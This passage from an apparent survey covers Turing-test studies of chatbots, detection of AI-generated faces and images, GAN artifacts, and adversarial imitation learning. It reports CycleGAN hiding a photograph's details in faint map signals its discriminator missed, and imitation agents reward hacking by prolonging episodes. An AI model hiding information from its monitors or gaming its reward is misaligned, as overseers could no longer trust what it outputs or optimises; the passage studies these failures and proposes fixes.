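Jones and Bergen attribute these verdicts to interrogators comparing each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave. Some judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, though few did either. A witness's lack of knowledge was also among the more reliable reasons for judging it human.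 The interrogators resembled a discriminator trained on polite, knowledgeable chatbots, and the persona lacked the traits they had learned to look for.

Jones and Bergen chose these models and the persona prompt because they performed best in a trial of seven models and five prompts. This is a mild form of optimisation against human judges, comparable to keeping a generator's highest-scoring samples, although nobody trained the models adversarially on the task. The main experiment used new games, so the high win rates aren't just lucky results carried over from the trial.

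### Whether the effect persists

Jones and Bergen repeated the test on Prolific with games of 15 minutes and a median of 44 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and won 59% of its games, a borderline result (p = 0.05 after correction for multiple tests). LLaMa won 56%, which isn't significantly above one half, and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 could have won less often than GPT-4.5 because the games were longer or because the prompt suited it less well. The game length and the model changed at the same time, so the two explanations can't be separated.

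Other tests of language models have not found a preference for the machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish, judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the model's true win rate could be between about one third and two thirds. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people saw pairs of online group discussions, one real and one simulated, and picked the real one 61% of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges of spoken dialogue were about 73% accurate.

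The evidence on faces is stronger. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 80 photographs of real faces and 80 faces generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. The researchers chose both sets by hand under the same rules, with no hats, glasses or hands over the face. When ordinary participants saw one face of each kind side by side, they identified the generated one only 42% of the time, so they mistook it for the real one in 58% of pairs. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, scored 54%, which isn't significantly different from guessing.

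The effect also appears in faces made with ChatGPT rather than StyleGAN. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), participants identified 20% of the ChatGPT faces as artificial, so they took about 80% to be real, compared with 62% of real photographs.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found no hyperrealism. Its 172 participants judged 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and did better than chance, so they called the real faces real more often than the generated ones. The different generator, the inclusion of several races, or the labelled examples that participants studied beforehand could explain the result. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) suggests that cloned voices do not yet produce the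 effect either.

Gray and colleagues also tested whether training helps. In about five minutes, they showed new participants typical flaws in generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave them feedback on ten practice trials. Ordinary participants then identified the generated face in 48% of pairs, so they no longer preferred the fakes but still couldn't tell them from real faces. Trained super-recognisers reached 64%. Both groups improved by similar amounts, so Gray and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers also use cues unrelated to such flaws. Ordinary participants' accuracy on pairs rose by more than ten percentage points for 30 of the 80 generated faces and fell for 28.

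## Traces in images that the discriminator misses

Generated images can look flawless to people and score well with their own generator's discriminator, yet a different program may identify them as generated almost every time. This couldn't happen at the ideal equilibrium, where no classifier does better than guessing. In practice, a generator only has to keep up with one discriminator until training stops. Some remaining faults are too faint for that discriminator to correct. Others persist because the generator's design makes them hard to avoid, or because another part of the training objective rewards them.

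### Training a fresh discriminator

The most direct check is to train a new classifier on the finished generator's images. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label equal numbers of real and generated images.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
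5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy on m test images follows a bell curve with mean ½ and variance 1/(4m). With 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so guessing would exceed 50.8% only about one time in 20. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the chance that the test detects a difference is about

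Φ((ε√m − ½·Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve below t, and α is the accepted rate of false alarms. With α = 5% and 10,000 test images, the test detects a true accuracy of 51% about 64% of the time and one of 52% about 99% of the time.

The accuracy also indicates the size of the difference. An optimal classifier is right with probability ½ + ½·d, where d is the share of generated items that would have to change for the distributions to match. For single numbers from the narrow generator in the earlier example, d is about 11%, so even an optimal classifier is right only 55% of the time. The test would need about 930 numbers to detect this difference with 95% probability.

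As with human judges, an accuracy near one half may only mean that the classifier is weak. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two other drawbacks. Part of the data is used to train the classifier, and accuracy is coarse because it counts only right and wrong answers. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) avoids the second problem by recovering the density ratio from the classifier's estimated probabilities.

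Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied their test to many DCGANs of different sizes, trained on images of bedrooms or faces for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. When the test worked directly on pixels, it separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every DCGAN, however good the images looked. Even the attractive ones contained faint checkerboard-like patterns. They note that a GAN's own discriminator can be a poor test of this kind because it may have overfitted to particular artifacts from the generator.

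A test that every generator fails can't be used to rank them, so the researchers first passed all the images through a network pretrained on photographs and gave the classifier only the resulting features. The test then gave different DCGANs different scores. The researchers suggest using such scores to choose between generators, though they admit that the rankings are hard to check objectively.

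### Droplets in StyleGAN images

Most images from the original StyleGAN contain a blob that looks like a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), Karras, Laine and colleagues traced it through the generator's layers. Each layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present at each position. The droplet first appears in maps of about 64 × 64 and grows stronger at higher resolutions. It is in the feature maps even when the final image doesn't clearly show it.

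The cause was a step called adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). It shifts and rescales each feature map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a new scale and offset that depend on the image's style. The initial rescaling erases any information carried by the maps' relative strengths.

Karras and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to get this information past the normalisation by creating a large local spike. A 64 × 64 map holds 4,096 values. If their standard deviation is 1 and one value rises to 640, the standard deviation of the whole map becomes about 10, and normalisation shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their size. A spike of 1,280 would shrink them to about a twentieth. The height of the spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, but the spike also leaves a blob in the picture.

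Their remedy, weight demodulation, bases the rescaling on the layer's weights instead of the contents of the map. If s is the style's scale for an input map and w a weight, the layer uses

w″ = s·w / √(Σ(s·w)² + ε)

where the sum runs over all the weights that contribute to the same output map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The root is the standard deviation the output would have if the inputs were independent with a standard deviation of 1. A spike in the actual map doesn't affect it, so the generator gains nothing by making one. The droplets disappeared completely, which supports the explanation, although it remains a hypothesis. FID on faces barely moved, from 4.40 to 4.39, so the standard measure of quality had given almost no sign of a fault present in nearly every image.

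*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports the same droplets in another network that uses AdaIN. It proposes a different fix, which keeps the normalisation but limits the scale and offset applied after it.

Karras and colleagues called the droplets puzzling because the discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent artifact. Their results don't rule out that it did. Perhaps one image in 1,000 lacked the droplet, and these images were severely corrupted. A discriminator that penalised droplets would still have scored a face with a droplet above a severely corrupted one. The generator may have kept producing droplets because its design allowed no better alternative, so a more sensitive discriminator might not have helped.

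StyleGAN had another fault that is easiest to see in a sequence of images. When a face should move smoothly, its teeth or eyes could stay in place and then jump to a new position. A discriminator that scores images separately never receives the sequence in which these jumps are obvious. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, a training method that starts with small images and adds finer layers later. Each layer has to produce the final image for a while, and they believe this makes it put too much fine detail in fixed places. StyleGAN2 instead trains all its layers from the start.

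### How upsampling changes the frequency spectrum

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to alternations between neighbouring pixels. The discrete Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. For a greyscale image I of H × W pixels, it gives

Î[k, l] = (1/HW)·Σ I[x, y]·exp(−2πi(xk/H + yl/W))

where the sum runs over all pixels, and k and l are the numbers of cycles the wave makes along the two sides of the image. The squared size of Î[k, l] is the wave's power. Averaging the power over all directions gives a single curve, the reduced spectrum, which runs from the lowest to the highest frequency. In photographs this curve falls steeply, so fine detail has very little power.

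Many generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging, or upsampling, a small grid of numbers. One method inserts zeros between the existing values for later layers to fill in. Applied to the row 1, 1, 1, 1, it gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. This is the sum of a constant ½ and a wave that alternates between +½ and −½, the fastest wave a row of pixels can hold. The flat row now has a strong high-frequency pattern, which in two dimensions looks like a checkerboard. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) showed mathematically in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that, in general, upsampling leaves copies of the spectrum at other frequencies.

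Interpolation weakens these copies. Nearest-neighbour upsampling repeats each value, and bilinear upsampling fills the gaps with averages of the neighbours. In a row of pixels, at three quarters of the highest frequency, nearest-neighbour upsampling leaves about 15% of the copy's power and bilinear upsampling leaves about 2%. But later layers then have less high-frequency content to work with.

*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) showed that common upsampling methods heavily distort the spectra of generated images. According to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), the paper used the reduced spectrum to detect fakes and proposed correcting the distortions by adding a term to the generator's loss that penalises departures from the spectrum of real images.

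### Whether the generator or the discriminator is to blame

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and the discriminator separately. To test the generator, they trained it without the discriminator to reproduce ten images, each from its own random input, by minimising the squared error of the pixels. They used two datasets, one of face photographs and one of artificial images with equally strong peaks at about 10% and 80% of the highest frequency.

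With bilinear upsampling, the generator had difficulty reproducing the high-frequency peak throughout training, and its squared error on the artificial images was more than 50 times that of a generator with zero insertion. With nearest-neighbour upsampling, the generator learned the high-frequency peak late. With zero insertion, it learned both peaks at about the same speed but left too much power at the highest frequency, which is characteristic of a checkerboard pattern.

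When Schwarz and colleagues added a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum, the checkerboard pattern disappeared. The generator's later layers could therefore compensate for zero insertion, but failing to do so had added little to the squared error. If one wave has a hundredth of another's amplitude, omitting it adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the squared error. The logarithmic loss measures relative errors, so faint waves matter as much as strong ones.

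To test the discriminator, the researchers removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using the training signal from a co-trained discriminator. The images acquired both artificial peaks at about the same speed, so the discriminator can detect high frequencies. It had trouble with low-power waves of any frequency. In photographs these are mostly the high frequencies, which makes the discriminator look insensitive to fine detail in general. Its downsampling steps, which shrink the image as it passes through the layers, also added artifacts to the training signal. A simple network without these steps brought the images closer to their targets.

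Upsampling biases the generator towards particular spectral errors, and the discriminator's signal is too weak to correct them at frequencies where photographs have little power. StyleGAN2 doesn't fully fit this account, because its images have too many high frequencies even though it uses bilinear upsampling, which produced too few in the isolated test.

Schwarz and colleagues also gave StyleGAN2 a second discriminator that scores only the reduced spectrum. They then trained a new classifier on a summary of each image's highest frequencies. The table shows how accurately the classifier told real images from generated ones with and without the second discriminator.

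| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Human faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Each accuracy comes from 200 test images, so guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and even the 66% for dogs is far above that. The dog images, whose spectra improved most, also had the largest increase in FID. Very different images can share a reduced spectrum, because averaging discards the direction of each wave and keeping only the transform's squared size discards its position. A generator can therefore score well with the second discriminator without making better pictures.

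### Detectors that recognise other generators

These faults would be of limited use for detecting fakes if each generator had its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on images from one GAN design, ProGAN, and tested it on ten others (*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, 2019). The training set contained 720,000 images in 20 categories, and half of the images were real. During training, they randomly blurred some images and compressed some as JPEG files.

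The researchers measured average precision, which is high when the detector ranks fakes above real images. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 50. The table gives some of the results for training without the blurring and compression, and for training with each applied to 10% of the images.

| Generator tested | Unaltered training images | Some blurred or compressed |
|---|---|---|
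| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN (translates between kinds of image) | 84.0 | 93.5 |
| GauGAN (draws scenes from layouts) | 67.0 | 89.5 |
| CRN (draws scenes, trained without a discriminator) | 93.5 | 98.2 |
| SAN (sharpens small photographs) | 93.6 | 70.5 |

Altering the training images usually helped even though the test images were unaltered. SAN was an exception, which makes sense because its output differs from a real photograph only in fine detail, and blurring removes that detail. The detector also succeeded on CRN, which learned without a discriminator but also builds images by repeated upsampling. This suggests that the shared traces come from the networks' design rather than from adversarial training. The detector also scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which came out after the paper was written.

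For most generators, the detector's score was only weakly related to how good an image looked to the researchers. They concluded that the detector was probably using low-level traces. The average spectra for most generators showed regular dots or lines, but those for ProGAN and BigGAN showed relatively few. The detector remained perfect on ProGAN images after blurring, so it can't have relied only on high frequencies.

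Wang and colleagues say the traces survive because GAN training never reaches equilibrium, so the generator never fully defeats its discriminator. They expected that detection could fail if training did reach equilibrium. They also note that a forger needs only one convincing image and can keep generating until one passes the detector. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) were less optimistic. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, they tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and judged them not yet robust enough for practical use, even against the generators of the time.

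### Detectors and the generators of 2025 and 2026

Old detectors mostly fail on new generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and matched them by subject with as many real ones. They tested 15 detectors as originally released, and most were right about half the time. The detector by Wang and colleagues was right 52.8% of the time, correctly identifying 96.2% of the real images but only 9.4% of the generated ones.

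None of the 15 detectors had an average precision above 59.2%, so they also ranked the images poorly. A badly placed threshold alone therefore doesn't explain the result, though it could produce such a result in a detector that ranked the images well.

When retrained on 12,660 of the new images, however, the same kind of detector reached 84.8% accuracy and caught 86.6% of the fakes. A new design by Ding and colleagues reached 88.5%. So recent images still differ measurably from real ones, but not in the ways older detectors had learned. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so this is closer to a classifier two-sample test than to a test of detecting unknown fakes. The real images came from an existing web collection. The researchers re-encoded every file in the same format, but earlier compression or resizing could have left differences unrelated to whether an image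 is generated.

A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test images. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.93%, but on a benchmark of older generators such as ProGAN, StyleGAN and DALL-E 2. Detection rates also vary between current generators. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, one detector caught 95% of the figures from a GPT image generator but only 12% of those from a generator called Banana. Most detectors in the benchmark also did clearly worse after images were compressed, blurred or had noise added.

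Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, report better results on unfamiliar generators. They start from DINOv3, a large network that learned general visual features from images without labels, and adapt it only briefly, because longer training tends to make a detector memorise traces of the generators in its training set. On 14 generators absent from training, the detector scored a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image 97.4% of the time on average. This figure doesn't depend on a threshold, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies in *AIGI-26*. A user would still have to choose a threshold that works for images from an unknown source.

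### A photograph hidden in a map

The traces described so far are by-products of how generators build images. CycleGAN produced one that had a function. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Each kind of image has its own discriminator. Because the training photographs and maps don't come in matching pairs, a further loss requires that translating an image there and back should return the original:

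‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

This was meant to make CycleGAN's map correspond to the place in the photograph. But the reconstructions were more accurate than the maps seemed to allow. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, yet G restored every dot.

An ordinary map can't contain this information, because many photographs with different roofs and trees correspond to the same map. If a roof is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) and the map doesn't show which, any guess G makes between 0 and 1 is wrong by ½ on average. A mark in the map that shows the colour removes this error, so the reconstruction loss rewards F for making the mark and G for reading it. There is ample room for such marks, since a colour map of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and F could store about 24 kilobytes by changing each by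 at most one brightness level out of 256.

The discriminator for maps gave no reward for the hidden signal and, if anything, should have discouraged it, because real maps don't contain such a signal. Chu and colleagues didn't measure the discriminator's response, so we can only infer why the signal survived. One reason may be that it was faint and concentrated in the high frequencies, since later experiments by Schwarz and colleagues showed that discriminators give poor guidance about low-power waves. It's also possible that the discriminator lowered its score slightly but the gain in reconstruction outweighed the penalty.

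Several tests exposed the signal. Chu and colleagues first increased the local contrast of a generated map, which revealed fine patterns in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this signal.

They then added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

Noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, was enough to change the reconstruction almost as much as possible. Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect. Most of the information G used must therefore have been in a faint, fine-grained pattern, because faint pixel noise shouldn't have mattered much if G had relied on the visible streets and parks.

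The researchers next tested how the signal encodes objects. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, in one of two places, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. The change from one tree spread far beyond its position, though G could still draw the tree after they removed the distant parts. Adding the same change to the map of another place didn't reliably produce a tree, so the code depends on the rest of the image.

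Finally, they showed that G could be made to output almost any image. They used gradient descent to find small changes to an arbitrary map that made G produce a chosen photograph of somewhere else. The altered map looked identical to the original. Adversarial attacks on classifiers use the same kind of search. CycleGAN's training does something similar at every step, because F learns to produce maps that make G output a particular photograph. G also adapts to make this easier, and the changes needed to force a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on.

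Chu and colleagues warn that other methods in which one network learns through another's output, including GANs, may have the same weakness. Hidden signals of this kind have also become an objection to proposals for AI systems that imitate people.

The researchers proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, where F could store the missing details openly. This addresses the incentive to hide them, which the reconstruction loss created, and leaves the discriminator unchanged. They suggest that preventing F from hiding information might instead lead the two generators to learn more meaningful correspondences. But G would then have to produce roof colours that the map doesn't show, and the reconstruction loss would still penalise errors.

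## Robots and simulated agents trained to imitate experts

Imitation learning trains a robot or a simulated agent from recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another program. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator scores how closely each step of the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, and the agent receives that score as its reward. Unlike an image, which gets one score, an agent collects a reward at every step, so it can increase its total reward by changing how long it keeps going, without imitating the expert any better. The discriminator may also tell the agent from the expert by details that the agent can't change, such as the colour of the robot's gripper.

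### Copying actions and matching behaviour

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It needs no discriminator, but its errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation the expert never met, where the recordings give no guidance, so another mistake becomes more likely. Even if mistakes stayed at 1% per step, an agent would have a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

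Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed matching everything the expert does over time instead of each action separately. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy π, which gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s of the environment. They describe its behaviour by its occupancy measure:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s)·Σ γ^t·P(state at time t is s)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Two different policies never have the same occupancy measure, so an agent that matched the expert's would have learned the expert's policy. Matching the recordings exactly would be a mistake, however, because they cover few of the possible situations, and the agent would have to avoid all the others. GAIL uses a discriminator to make a looser comparison, repeating three steps:

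1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator D learns to tell these state–action pairs from the expert's.
3. The policy changes slightly to increase the agent's total reward, where each step earns −log(1 − D(s, a)).

Unlike a GAN's training program, GAIL usually can't calculate how a small change to an action would affect the total reward, because the action's consequences depend on the environment's physics. It therefore uses reinforcement learning, which tries out actions and makes those that led to more reward more likely. The total includes later rewards, so the agent can learn to return to familiar situations after a mistake.

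Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Their experts were programs trained on each task's score, which the imitators never received. The table gives average scores on five of the tasks with the smallest set of recordings. Each recording contained about 50 state–action pairs.

| Task | Recordings | Random actions | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
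| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm reaching a target) | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL matched the expert on several hard tasks from very few recordings. The exception was Reacher, where it did worse than random actions. GAIL also needs a lot of practice, about 75 million steps for the humanoid, while behavioral cloning needs none.

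### When it pays never to finish

The reward −log(1 − D) comes from the original GAN objective and is always positive, so an agent can collect more reward by taking more steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how this distorts imitation in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. Programs normally give no reward after a task ends, so an agent that finishes gives up all future rewards.

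Suppose the expert finishes a task in 10 steps and γ is 0.99. An agent that copies the expert perfectly gets D = 0.5 and earns −ln 0.5 = 0.693 per step, for a discounted total of

0.693·(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 6.6

A second agent is a poor copy. The discriminator gives it only D = 0.2, so it earns 0.223 per step, but it never finishes:

0.223/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 22

The poor copy earns more than three times as much as the expert, and would still earn more with any D above about 0.064. This is reward hacking, even though the discriminator correctly scores every step of the poor copy below the expert's. It happens because the rewards are always positive and are added up only until the task ends.

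Kostrikov and colleagues made the same point with an optimal discriminator and a task with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both, so the discriminator scores it ½. Finishing makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it scores ⅔. Going back scores 0 because the expert never does it. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, so the total is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

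Training the discriminator further doesn't remove this incentive. However many detours the agent makes, moving from 1 to 2 remains half of its steps and still scores ½. With n detours per episode, the reward for finishing rises to ln(n + 2), and another detour pays as long as

0.99·ln 2 > (1 − 0.99²)·ln(n + 2)

This holds until n reaches about 10¹⁵.

Using log D as the reward creates the opposite bias. It is always negative, so each step lowers the agent's total reward and the agent benefits from ending the episode. If the expert walks indefinitely, a perfect copy loses 0.693 per step, about 69 in total, while an agent that falls over on its first step loses only 4.6 even if D is 0.01. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn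 to end the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator also score what happens after an episode ends. They add an artificial end state that follows the last real step and repeats forever, in both the expert's recordings and the agent's. In the 10-step example, an agent that finishes like the expert would then keep earning 0.693 per step in the end state, for a total of about 69, well above the 22 for never finishing. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can learn that the end state distinguishes the agent from the expert, so falling no longer brings an advantage.

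The researchers replaced the discriminator on Hopper with an untrained one that always output ½, to show how well an agent can score from the reward formula alone. The agent received the same positive reward for every step until it fell. Without any demonstrations, it scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from behavioural cloning. A good score on a task that rewards staying upright is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

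The bias did the most harm on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no score for the end state, the agent failed completely. With the full method, it learned the tasks quickly. The full method also reused experience from earlier in training, which cut the practice it needed by a factor of about 10 on average. The documentation for `imitation`, a software library that includes GAIL, now has a warning that episodes of different lengths leak information about the reward, and the library rejects them by default.

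### Irrelevant details in camera images

Scoring the end state corrects the total reward, but each score must also depend on the behaviour that matters. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that it often doesn't when the discriminator receives camera images. Early in training, the discriminator can recognise the agent by its clumsy movements. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to rely more on other differences between the agent's images and the expert's. If the agent can't influence those differences, the reward no longer helps it improve.

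The researchers trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects, using 100 human demonstrations per task. Several experiments tested whether irrelevant details caused the failures:

- They changed the colour of the gripper in the expert's recordings. GAIL became worse at lifting a block.
- They added two blocks that had nothing to do with the task. Every version of GAIL got worse, while behavioural cloning did about as well as before.
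- They started the agent's training episodes with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, so that block positions no longer gave the agent away. GAIL did much better.
- They gave the discriminator 25 new demonstrations. It scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below ½, as if they came from the agent.

The last two results are good evidence that the discriminator had memorised the 100 starting arrangements. An optimal discriminator would ignore the positions of the extra blocks, because they follow the same distribution for the expert and the agent. The gripper's colour is a different problem, because even an optimal discriminator would use it. If the expert's gripper is always dark and the agent's always light, the density ratio is zero for every image of the agent. An optimal discriminator would then score all the agent's behaviour 0, good or bad,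 so more demonstrations wouldn't help.

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, penalises the discriminator for using details that are present before any meaningful behaviour begins. It takes the first 10 images of each episode, when the expert and the agent have hardly moved. Anything that separates these images is probably irrelevant. If G is the usual training objective, which the discriminator tries to raise, TRAIL replaces it with

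G(expert, agent) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½]·G(early expert, early agent)

The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] is 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early images correctly, and 0 otherwise. When the factor is 1, training pushes the discriminator to classify the early images less accurately.

TRAIL also stops an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Successful behaviour therefore remains rare in the agent's data, and the discriminator keeps classifying it as the expert's. This deliberately keeps training away from the equilibrium where every score is ½ and no behaviour earns the agent more reward than any other.

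The table shows approximate rewards for lifting a block, out of a maximum of 200. Both methods stopped episodes early, so they differ only in the penalty on early images. "Altered images" means that training randomly changed the images' brightness, colours and cropping.

| Task | Altered images | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| One block | No | 115 | 165 |
| Two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
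| Two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With extra blocks, TRAIL needed altered training images as well as its penalty to succeed. Early images also don't show irrelevant differences that appear later, such as a change in lighting during the task. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may need different comparison sets, and they tested only in simulation. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead trains the discriminator to prefer features with a stable connection to the expert. The paper warns that irrelevant correlations can otherwise lead a policy towards states that don't amount to meaningful behaviour.

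### Human and artificial demonstrations

Most tests of adversarial imitation use demonstrations from trained programs because they are easy to produce. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested whether the findings also hold for human demonstrations. They trained more than 500,000 agents, randomly varying over 50 design choices. Eight of their ten tasks used demonstrations from trained programs. The other two, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, used human demonstrations.

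The study confirmed the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had described. On tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when the program ignored the end state, but not when it scored that state. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the bias had caused much of the learning in the runs that ignored the end state.

Results on artificial demonstrations were a poor guide to results on human ones:

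| Design choice | Artificial demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Giving the discriminator actions as well as states | Usually helped | Hurt |
| Limiting the discriminator's flexibility | Mattered less | Mattered more |

One reason may be that the agent couldn't copy the people exactly. They sometimes paused to think and decided for themselves when to stop, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Let p be the expert's distribution of states and actions and q the agent's. With an optimal discriminator, the average of the first reward is

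E_q[log D* − log(1 − D*)] = E_q[log(p/q)] = −KL(q, p)

This falls to minus infinity if the agent does something the expert never does. The reward −log(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2, so the penalty for an unavoidable difference stays limited. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit made the reward work better with human data. Only two tasks used human data, and some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed, so the reversal is more a reason for caution about artificial tests than a basis for choosing rewards.

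The study also tested whether starting from a cloned policy speeds up GAIL, as Ho and Ermon had expected. The gain was very small in most tasks. The cloned policy usually got worse at first because it was learning from a discriminator that had not yet been trained.

Orsini and colleagues judged agents by their task scores, which don't show whether the agents behave like people. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) found that agents can navigate a video game successfully without seeming human. They trained six classifiers to tell recordings of people from recordings of agents, including two whose designs were equivalent to discriminators used in imitation learning. The best classifiers agreed well with human judges when comparing people with agents, but none could reliably predict which agents people would find more human-like. Training an agent to raise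 such a classifier's score might therefore not make it seem more human.

### Learning from a fixed set of teacher recordings

Recent work applies adversarial imitation to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A strong model can teach a weaker one by rating the student's actions, but this requires the teacher's probabilities, which may not be available from a commercial system. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses only recordings of the teacher, an approach also used with language models.

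The student had 7 billion parameters and controlled a simulated arm that had to put an object on a plate. Before the new training, it succeeded in 26.2% of test episodes, compared with 93.8% for the teacher. The teacher supplied 1,280 recordings, and nothing more during training. From these, the discriminator received 12,800 snapshots of the arm's eight joint positions, but no information about the object or the plate.

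The first attempts failed, and the discriminator's accuracy was clearly a poor guide to whether the student was learning. A version of the discriminator that also received the student's actions reached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, but the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. Weakening the discriminator to 70–80% accuracy made no difference. The student improved only after Zhu and Wang raised its learning rate 25-fold while keeping the same discriminator design. Its success rate then reached 68.8%, though the learning rate may not explain the whole gain because the runs also differed in length.

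Training four times on each batch of experience instead of once raised success to 76.6%. A student rated directly by the teacher reached 81.6% with a fifth as much practice. Each figure comes from 256 test episodes, so the five-point gap has a standard error of about 3.6 points and could be due to chance.

An episode counts as a success here if the object was on the plate at some point. In one episode, the student put it there, then picked it up again and took it away. Only 58.6% of the best student's episodes ended with the object on the plate. The discriminator scored only the arm's joints, so it could give the same score whether or not the object was still in place. This can't fully explain the lost successes, because the student rated by the teacher lost even more, falling from 81.6% at some point to 59.4% at the end, and the teacher fell from 93.8% to 77.3%.

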